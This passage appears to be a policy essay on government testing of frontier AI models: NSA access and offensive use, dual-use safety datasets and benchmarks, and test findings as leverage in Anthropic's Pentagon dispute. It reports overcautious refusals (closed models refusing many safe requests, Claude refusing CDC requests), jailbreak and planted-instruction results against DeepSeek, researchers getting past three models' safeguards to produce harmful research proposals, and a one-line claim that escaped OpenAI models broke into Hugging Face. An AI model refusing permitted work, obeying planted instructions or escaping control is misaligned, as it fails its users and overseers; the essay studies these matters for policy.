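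Section 3 gave the government 60 days to set up two things. The first is a classified process for testing models' advanced hacking ability. Officials use it to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in setting up the process.

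The second is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that joins can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the two choose together. These partners are supposed to include operators of critical infrastructure, who would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Government agencies that hack could therefore have the model up to 30 days before hospitals and power companies do.

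The White House order calls for "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk as conditions of that access, and for "intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements", but it defines none of these terms. The word "use" can be read in at least two ways. It may limit what agencies can do with the model. Or it may apply only to intellectual property, which would protect the developer's designs from copying but leave an agency free to run the model against a foreign network. A firm use restriction would permit only evaluation and specify what happens to the prompts, tools and outputs when the 30 days end. The order leaves these decisions to the agencies that write the framework.

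A developer who believed an agency had broken the conditions could not sue under the order, because section 5(c) rules out any enforceable rights. Such clauses are standard in executive orders, and a developer might still have a claim under a signed contract or a statute. The owners of a hacked network abroad would have no such contract.

Section 2 of the order also directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get defensive tools, including the same covered frontier models where appropriate. A separate national security directive in June called on defence and intelligence agencies to get the most capable models to their staff quickly, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). An agency under both instructions would find it natural to treat the test as the first stage of a purchase.

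### The August framework and the NSA's request for every model

The 60 days ran out on August 1. Two days later, a White House official told reporters that the framework was ready but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House did not disclose the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and it would not say who had seen the document (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of offensive ability.

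The framework was the obvious place to define "use". The public cannot tell whether it does.

In August the White House told leading developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and change. This is a strange gap in a safety programme, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and its developer cannot take it back. An intelligence agency loses little from the exclusion, because it can download the models itself. The White House may have had other reasons, such as sparing smaller developers the burden.

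On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an event in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models". *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was taking a key role in the testing programme. Kosiba said it was in talks with several companies to carry out the White House's directive on testing. According to ExecutiveGov, the strategy was also meant to speed up the NSA's acquisition of AI. If so, the same talks covered both testing and buying the models.

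Kosiba did not name the companies, say which models the agency already used, or confirm that any developer had given it an unreleased model. The access could take several forms, including using a company's hosted service, running a copy inside a government-controlled environment, or testing the security of classified networks. He stressed that people would "double-, triple-check" what the models produced to keep the agency within the law. Staying within the law would not rule out spying abroad, which US law permits the NSA to do.

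The agency's role may be larger than officials have described. On December 6, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. It also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several", and likened this to a secret regulatory regime. VandeHei named no sources, and *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cautioned that The Next Web had not independently verified the account.

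Section 3(c) of the order rules out any licensing requirement, but if VandeHei is right, the scheme is less voluntary than that implies. An agency with its own use for a model would also have a say in when everyone else could get access to it.

### Mythos at the NSA

The best-known case of an AI model moving from defence to offence began outside this framework, with Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* summarises an Axios report, based on two unnamed sources, that the NSA was already using the model in April 2026.

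Some of the NSA's work with Mythos was defensive, the purpose for which Anthropic had offered the model. In June, the NSA found several vulnerabilities in its own systems while testing Mythos, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026).

In early June the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with Anthropic's help. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to guide its use of the model and customise it for particular tasks. One person close to the arrangement said that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It was unclear whether the agency had used Mythos in a live operation or whether the engineers were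 helping with one.

The account comes from unnamed sources, two according to a Russian summary of the report in Mail.ru's *СМИ*. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny it, and Anthropic did not comment. No one appears to have publicly confirmed or denied it since. When Kosiba discussed the agency's use of AI in August, he did not identify its models.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* and Semafor repeat the same claim without adding evidence. Offensive work could range from building attack tools to breaking into a foreign network, and the accounts do not make clear how far the NSA had gone.

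If the *Financial Times* is right, access that Anthropic had presented as defensive became access for offensive purposes within about two months. Anthropic took part, so the report is not evidence that anyone misused test data or broke an agreement. The NSA kept its access even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had blacklisted Anthropic. The Decoder notes that the ban exempted supply to the agency.

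Anthropic's consent resolves only one objection to repurposing. The other organisations that received Mythos in April had joined a defensive project. Some of them make software that runs in China and Iran as well as in the United States, and a flaw that the NSA found in that software with Mythos would expose their customers. The public accounts do not show whether these organisations knew about the offensive work, or what the NSA does with flaws it finds this way.

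Axios reported in April that Britain's intelligence services also had access to Mythos, through the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. Axios did not explain what they did with the model, and evaluating it would be a legitimate reason to have access. Still, this is the closest that public reporting comes to showing a testing body supplying a model to intelligence services, and it too relies on unnamed sources.

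### Weaknesses in encryption

Developers also tell governments what their models have discovered. The most sensitive case so far concerns encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages, bank transfers and state secrets private. The NSA protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so a weakness in a widely used method can both expose American secrets and help the agency read foreign ones.

On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies' assurance that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA's own notice was more urgent. It called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and asked operators of sensitive government systems to move to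 stronger methods, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

VandeHei also describes what happened before the announcement. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to the NSA and CAISI since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused.

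The documented response was defensive. The NSA warned the public, published instructions for replacing vulnerable encryption methods and, by VandeHei's account, moved faster than the companies had expected. But intelligence agencies, including American ones, also store encrypted traffic that they cannot yet read, and the same discovery could help them read it. Replacing the encryption protects only future messages, so the NSA could warn Americans and still try to read old foreign traffic. It is not known whether the agency has done so, and the companies that reported the weaknesses would probably never find out.

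### Should the same agency test models and use them?

The first argument for involving the NSA is its skill. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the people and technical ability to red-team the strongest models, though CISA's staff might disagree. The alternative inside government, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), is small. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and had no permanent director in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

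Hacking units' experience of real intrusions also improves their tests. A tester who has only seen practice networks may be impressed by a trick that would fail against an ordinary company, or overlook a modest skill that would save a real attacker weeks of work.

The second argument is speed. Anthropic has estimated that tools comparable to Mythos could be widely available within six to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. If an American lead lasts a year, an agency that spent six months evaluating a model and then six months buying it would use up the whole lead. The article, which draws on a Politico report, describes a task force spanning the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both, set it up in the spring to get commercial models onto the most secret networks. Most of its technical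 expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, told Politico that AI was becoming essential to both attack and defence.

Punto Informatico's *NSA usa Claude Mythos per attacchi informatici* quotes, in Italian, a person close to Anthropic who told the *Financial Times* that good defence comes from building good offence, and that adversaries will build attack agents whether or not the United States does. The first claim holds only if the people who patch software learn what the attackers learned. That happened when the NSA found holes in its own systems, but with EternalBlue it took years, if the former officials who spoke to *The Washington Post* were right. If rivals will soon have similar models, that is also a reason to use the short lead to patch software, because patches keep working after the lead has gone.

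The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects to how much power section 3 gives one official. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) likewise describes the designation as controlled by the director.

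The paper's main concern is error, but an agency that wants to use the models it reviews also has a conflict of interest. A low threshold would give it access to more models, and a slow review would give it more time with each one before anyone else had it. Developers would have trouble detecting either, because the benchmark is classified and the agencies share their assessments "as appropriate". There is no public evidence that the NSA has set the threshold or timed its reviews to gain more access.

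The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors. These centres take no money from the developers whose models they would judge, already have secure facilities and could start under existing contracts. Their assessments would be a real check on mistakes but would do less about the conflict of interest, because the Department of War sponsors several of the centres and would choose the assessors.

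Foreign developers have the most reason to avoid giving CAISI access to their models. All five companies with CAISI agreements are American, except London-based Google DeepMind, which is American-owned, and they can lobby in Washington and sue in US courts if something goes wrong. A French or Chinese developer would be giving an unreleased model to a government that might want to use it against the developer's own country.

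The NSA has faced this distrust before, even from allies. In 2013, documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the agency had planted a weakness in a method for generating random numbers, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published as a standard. The institute withdrew the method. A few years later, the NSA proposed two encryption methods, Simon and Speck, to the international standards body ISO. Delegates from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel objected, some because they suspected the agency knew how to break the methods. The NSA insisted both were secure, and nobody showed otherwise, but ISO dropped them in 2018.

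The NSA's expertise was of little help when it proposed the Simon and Speck ciphers as international standards, because other delegations could not tell whether it was advising them as a protector of codes or as a breaker of them. AI testing requires more trust, because the delegates could study the ciphers themselves, whereas a foreign developer could not read the testing framework or see the benchmark. If the developer declined to take part, American testers could still examine its model once it was on sale, but too late to affect how the company released it.

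## Safety datasets that help build the hazard

Safety researchers publish toxicity data, dangerous questions and successful attacks so that other people can build filters and check results. Someone who wants to cause harm can learn from the same material. Anyone can download a published dataset, and its publisher cannot recall the copies, whereas an intelligence agency that wants an unreleased AI model has to reach an agreement with its developer.

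Labels make this possible because a program trained on many examples that people have marked as harmful or harmless can estimate how harmful a new example is. A search program can find the worst examples using the same estimate that a filter uses to remove them, and more accurate labels improve both programs.

### One changed sign

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, of a small drug-discovery company, and two co-authors from outside it reported what happened when they tried this with the company's own software. The company had been invited to speak at a Swiss conference on new technology and weapons treaties, and until then its staff had not thought about how someone might misuse their work. The software proposes new molecules, scores each one and moves its search towards higher scores. In simplified form:

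score = benefit − weight × toxicity

The software scores each molecule as its benefit minus its toxicity multiplied by a weight. Benefit is the predicted useful effect, and toxicity is the harm predicted from data on known chemicals. The researchers changed the minus to a plus. Suppose one molecule has a benefit of 8 and a toxicity of 1, and another has a benefit of 7 and a toxicity of 9. With a weight of 1, the first scores 7 and the second −2, so the software ranks the safer one higher. After the change, the same toxicity data give scores of 9 and 16, so the software ranks the more toxic one higher.

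In under six hours the software generated about 40,000 molecules that passed the researchers' threshold. Some were known chemical weapons absent from the training data, which suggests the predictions tracked real toxicity. Others were new, and the software predicted that some of them would be more toxic than the known weapons.

Nobody made any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction. The researchers also did not check whether a chemist could make them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such software and how much it would then produce, but not that any particular structure was toxic.

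The experiment drew wide press coverage and a sceptical reply from von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*. He agrees that anyone in the field could reverse the objective within hours, and for that reason considers the point trivial. He thinks a real threat is very unlikely because models of the time could not reliably tell whether a molecule was practical to make, a weapon needs other properties besides toxicity, and governments that want chemical weapons already have effective ones. He fears that alarm would bring rules that slow medical research without stopping a determined government.

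His objections seriously weaken the 40,000 figure, which is a count of predictions, but he accepts the point about labels. Still, hiding toxicity data would be a poor remedy, because drug companies need them to keep dangerous compounds away from patients. Urbina's team took a narrower step, leaving details of their method out of the published article but sharing them with the journal's reviewers.

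### A public question set and a restricted one

AI evaluators face a similar choice about the questions they use to test models for dangerous knowledge. The best-known public set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe its 4,157 multiple-choice questions, of which 2,225 concern hacking, 1,520 biology and 412 chemistry. They published the set because developers' own tests were private, so other researchers could not study the risk or compare ways of reducing it.

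They also accepted that collecting sensitive information directly would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that comes before the dangerous part, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Experts flagged any question they thought sensitive, and the team removed it at once. Two more experts then checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls.

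The team kept 122 of the removed biology questions private and used them as a check. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions. Li and colleagues then applied their method for "unlearning", which means altering a trained model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge. The larger model's score on the public biology questions fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%, and its score on the private questions fell similarly. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge dropped only from 72.9% to 69.0%. But the smaller model also largely lost its knowledge of introductory virology, because the method could not cleanly separate it from the hazardous material.

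The private questions gave Li and colleagues good evidence that the public ones work as a stand-in. Li and colleagues say their method does not stop people from teaching the knowledge back to a model they have downloaded. Someone doing that could rely on the same evidence and use the public questions to check whether it had worked, though they would learn little from the questions themselves.

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, covers practical knowledge. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes 322 questions, 221 of them with images, drawn from the experience of 68 virologists. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The team left out a small portion of material it judged too hazardous and dropped questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Virologists averaged 22.1% on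 questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test.

SecureBio's announcement does not offer the questions for download or explain who may have them. At least one developer has used them, because the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model's results on the text-only part. The test's design gives two reasons to withhold it. First, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that the answers are not supposed to be on the internet, so publishing them would spoil the test and let developers train their models on it. Second, a virologist's advice on a failed experiment would help a novice more than a textbook fact. SecureBio does say that all the techniques are standard ones that scientists use every day for beneficial research, so the danger comes from the expertise as a whole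 rather than any single answer.

Restricting access to the test makes it harder to check. The Beam report counts 279 questions in the full set, 172 of which need images. That leaves 107 text-only questions, while SecureBio counted 101. The test has presumably changed, but outsiders cannot see which questions were removed or added, or whether the new set is easier. WMDP has changed as well. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) lists 3,668 questions for it, but anyone with copies of both versions can find the difference.

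Pressure to withhold safety datasets will probably grow as tests deal more directly with the hazard. The Beam report gives results on a newer Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which focuses on organisms that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons.

### What an attack record can teach

An attack record is also a labelled dataset, because it shows which attempts got past a model's safeguards and which did not. Developers use such records to train models to refuse, which *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists among the usual ways of making models safer. But a model can also learn from the successful attempts to produce more like them. Developers can legitimately use such a model to test new systems faster than people can, but others could use it to attack systems already in service.

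How much a record helps an attacker depends on how far the recorded attack got. *CyberDualEval*, a benchmark released in November 2026 by Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, offers one measurement of this, using 430 tasks built from known software flaws and hacking-contest problems. For each task, a model is asked to explain the flaw, write a proof of concept (a small demonstration that the flaw is real), and then write a full attack. Three security experts rated every proof of concept from 1, which shows only that the flaw can be reached, to 4, which does the damage itself or needs only trivial changes to do so.

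The researchers then asked two freely downloadable models to write full attacks, with and without a finished proof of concept to start from.

| Rating of the proof of concept | Model | Attacks that worked without it | Attacks that worked with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| 3 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
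| 4 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

Both models also used far less computation when they had the proof of concept. Because the jump began at level 3, Saebo and colleagues drew their main line between safe and risky requests just below it. The samples are small and the attacks ran against isolated targets. Still, the pattern suggests that a red team's record showing that a system can fail may be fairly safe to share, while one containing a nearly finished attack is not.

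The rule would be hard to apply. When two of the three experts rated the same proof of concept, they put it on opposite sides of the line more than one time in six. A red team sorting thousands of records would make many such judgments, often with less time for each.

### How researchers decide what to publish

Saebo and colleagues published their benchmark and code. They concede that malicious users could use it to study models' safety limits, test ways round refusals or practise on its targets, though they think this unlikely. Their safeguards are a licence, a statement of intended uses and warnings against unauthorised testing, all of which a criminal can ignore. The choice of material protects people better, because the tasks come from existing public collections and reveal no zero-days. Unpatched machines remain exposed, as they were before the release.

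The paper also identifies which models comply with risky requests. Five of the seven closed models, which run only on their providers' servers, refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three downloadable models refused almost nothing and succeeded at about 60% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. An attacker could use these results to choose a model. Defenders need them too. After OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face found that leading models would not help with its defence and switched to downloadable ones.

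In *Forbidden Science*, Noever and McKee (2025) also study overcautious refusals, and they argue that safety tests have to be open so that others can repeat them. They published 512 prompts, mostly about controlled substances, that were meant to do little practical harm if a model answered them. They also released the models' replies and reasoning. One of the four models tried to answer everything, and Noever and McKee note that a model's explanation of a refusal can give away a hint. A risk assessment that covers only the prompts misses the risk from the replies and reasoning.

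Hashemi and colleagues started with 51 published papers on language technology, chosen for their potential for misuse. They got past the safeguards of three AI models and had each model turn every paper into a proposal for harmful research. They published their prompts in full. One proposal was to find the biases that a bias-detection tool for language models would miss, so that a propagandist could use them. Nobody carried out any of the proposals. Only the same three models assessed them, and their ratings of how feasible and sound the plans were differed strongly. The study shows that AI can suggest harmful uses for open research, including research meant to make AI fairer, but not how many of those uses would work.

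The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) treats access to biological data as a continuum, with free public release at one end. Some developers leave risky data out of training. The makers of the biological model Evo 2 excluded data on pathogens that infect humans, according to Euronews (2026). This protects only the model they trained, because anyone who finds the data elsewhere can add them back, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out. The biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have such data, but that nobody should post them where downloads are anonymous. She also said that developers have to guess which data are dangerous because there is no expert-backed guidance.

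### Evidence that release increases misuse

Saebo and colleagues show that a finished proof of concept helps a model complete an attack. Other researchers trained Evo 2 on some of the viral sequences that its makers had left out, and it became better at predicting human viruses it had not seen. In both cases, the data made a model more capable under test conditions, and no one was trying to do harm. None of the works discussed here measures whether misuse rose after a safety dataset came out.

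Researchers can't easily tell whether a released safety dataset has helped someone cause harm. Attackers have no reason to reveal which dataset helped them, and researchers can't question people who downloaded it anonymously. Someone without the dataset may also find the same facts in a textbook or get them from a model. If no harm is linked to a dataset in the year after its release, that could mean that the data were harmless, that nobody dangerous wanted them, or that no one traced the harm back to them.

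The benefits of openness are easier to see. WMDP gave researchers a common way to test unlearning, which a private set could not have done, and they were still using it in 2026. Li and colleagues also filtered the public set so that it contained little an attacker would need. For question sets built this way, the case for release is stronger than the case for secrecy. The case for release is weaker for answers drawn from experts' unwritten knowledge, and weakest for working attacks, where the best available measurements show a direct gain to whoever holds the record.

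Registered access, the arrangement Pannu favours, would suit the last two kinds. It would also help fill the gap in the evidence, because a publisher that knew who held a dataset could look into what happened afterwards. But the publisher would need to protect its list of people who had asked for dangerous material, and the police might want to see it.

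## Test findings used as pressure on companies and rival states

An official who has seen an unpublished test finding can use it to put pressure on a company. Publishing the finding removes that advantage, because everyone then has the same material. If a government agency learns that an unreleased model can break into most of the networks in a test, it can ask the developer to fix the model. It can also hint that the finding will cause trouble unless the developer agrees to something else.

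### Three conditions for coercion

An official can use a test finding to coerce a developer when three conditions hold at once. The official has information that outsiders lack, so they cannot judge how serious the finding is. The official can choose whether to publish the finding, act on it or ignore it. And the developer fears a sanction that the official can impose, such as a delayed release or a lost contract.

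A threat based on test findings is weaker if the scores are published, because other researchers can check and dispute them. It is also weaker if officials must respond to each score in a fixed way, because they cannot offer a lighter response in exchange for a concession. A developer that needs neither government approval nor government customers can refuse the demand.

Suppose the government institute in the invented test threatened to publish the score of the model with reduced safeguards just before launch unless the developer sold the model to an intelligence agency it had turned away. The score would be accurate and publishing it might be lawful, but the threat would still be coercive because the demand has nothing to do with the danger the test revealed. Under ordinary enforcement, the developer could end the matter by fixing the model.

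No official is publicly known to have used a test score as leverage in this way, but this would be hard to detect because the NSA's director judges models by a classified benchmark.

### Real violations and improper threats

The US Supreme Court considered when enforcement becomes coercion in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, decided on May 30, 2024. Maria Vullo ran the New York department that supervises insurers. The NRA, a gun-rights group, offered its members insurance through companies she supervised, and some of the policies broke state law. After a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, she met executives from the insurance market Lloyd's. The NRA alleged that she told them about violations across the market and made clear that she would overlook them if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. *Supreme Court Decides NRA v. Vullo*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker,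 quotes the Court calling the alleged offer a "not-so-subtle, sanctions-backed threat".

Vullo could pursue the violations and criticise the NRA, but the justices held unanimously that she could not use her powers over insurers to punish the group's gun advocacy. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the line as falling between officials' attempts to "convince" and to "coerce". An official who uses a finding to make an improper threat therefore cannot defend the threat by showing that the finding is true.

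In a passage reproduced by Constitutional Law Reporter, the justices also observed that voters are an especially poor check on an official who makes threats in a private meeting. Voters would be an even weaker check in AI testing, where the finding may also be secret.

*Vullo* gives developers only limited protection. The Court had to assume the NRA's allegations were true because it was deciding only whether the lawsuit could proceed. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. The Supreme Court's ruling also concerns speech in particular, so a developer could rely on it if an official threatened the company for publishing a critical report, but would need a different legal argument if the official wanted earlier access to a model or a lower price.

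### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 Judge Rita Lin applied *Vullo* to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude models. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) contains a detailed chronology that both sides mostly accept.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon in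 private emails that training and testing Claude had convinced the company that the model was not safe for either purpose.

By January the argument had reached the press. On February 24 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, barring it from sensitive military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

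Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. Under Secretary Emil Michael's four-page memorandum justifying the designation is dated March 2, three days after the announcement. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and told him they were "very close".

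### What the government cited

The government does not appear to have used Anthropic's safety tests against the company. Judge Lin's account of the record mentions Amodei's emails, an essay he published in January, a newspaper interview and press reports, but no system card or test result.

Michael's memorandum made claims that testing could have supported or undermined. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might "drift" as the company added data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers evaluate every new Claude model before it goes into use, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations. The record does not explain why they would miss such problems. Anthropic also gave unrebutted evidence that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model after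 delivery. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited one failure in actual use. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result or thought the refusals were malicious.

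Anthropic's own findings still contributed to the dispute. The company told the Pentagon what its model could not safely do and refused to sell it for those uses. The Pentagon treated the refusal as a danger. A developer that had found the same weaknesses and kept quiet could have signed the contract. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned in a court brief that the government's actions would chill debate among the people who best understand the technology's risks.

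### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It lost in one and won in the other.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | Federal district court, one judge | D.C. Circuit, three appeal judges |
| Decision | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
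| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes; Congress was concerned with sabotage by an adversary | No; the effect on military systems is enough |
| Effect | Permanent injunction | Designation remains in force |

Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and ignored steps the statute requires. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had never argued otherwise. The company's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in the Washington case opens by accepting the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. Anthropic objected to a sanction that reached far beyond the contract.

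The Washington judges gave more weight to the military's needs and in April refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI during a war. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

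Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority in September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the statute depends on what a supplier does rather than why. They also relied on what they called Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. A news story carried by Formosa Deportiva quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

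The majority has a serious point that a commander needs to know whether software will refuse an order during an operation, since a refusal does the same damage whatever its motive. The lawyer Joel Thayer, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), criticises Judge Lin for giving too little weight to that uncertainty. But the Pentagon could have removed the uncertainty by buying a different model. It is harder to say whether it also needed to stop other contractors from using Claude on its projects.

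If restrictions built into a model can make its developer a supply-chain risk, a system card that reports how often the model refuses requests is evidence for designating the developer as one. A candid account of erratic behaviour would support the argument about unpredictability raised at the hearing. The government won the Anthropic case without using such documents, but another agency could now use them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* predicts that the ruling will reach beyond Anthropic to any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

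On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

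### Published grades for Chinese models

Governments also use test findings against rival countries, and often run the tests only to publish the results. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, including for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese company DeepSeek on September 30.

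CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. It ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models on its own servers. The best American model solved over 20% more software-engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to distract them. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

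CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. It judged Kimi to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models. It also found heavy censorship in Kimi's Chinese answers and much less in its English ones.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted. His department houses CAISI, controls exports of advanced chips to China and runs a programme to promote American AI abroad, so it evaluates competitors of the products it promotes. Some of the best-known restrictions on DeepSeek predate the assessment. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices early in 2025, largely over the security of users' data. CAISI's tests had little bearing on that concern, because a copy run on CAISI's own servers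 does not send users' conversations to DeepSeek.

Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, objected that CAISI had found no backdoor, spyware or data theft, and had presented ordinary weaknesses in safety training as a threat to the country. The comparison of safeguards also favours closed models, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters that a downloaded copy lacks. The comparison is fair for a business choosing between the two, which would face the same difference, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully each company trained its model. The political test covered only one government's propaganda, so it could not show whether American models repeat US government propaganda.

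These objections are possible because the findings are public. Anyone can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat many of the tests, which limits how much CAISI could exaggerate. The assessments put commercial pressure on DeepSeek, but they don't meet the first condition for coercion.

In May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that products from the American chipmaker Micron had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The regulator did not publish the technical findings, so outsiders could not check them. Many observers took the ban as retaliation for American restrictions on chip sales to China. The timing fits that explanation, but the regulator never linked the two, and outsiders cannot rule out a real flaw.

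### Findings that stay unpublished

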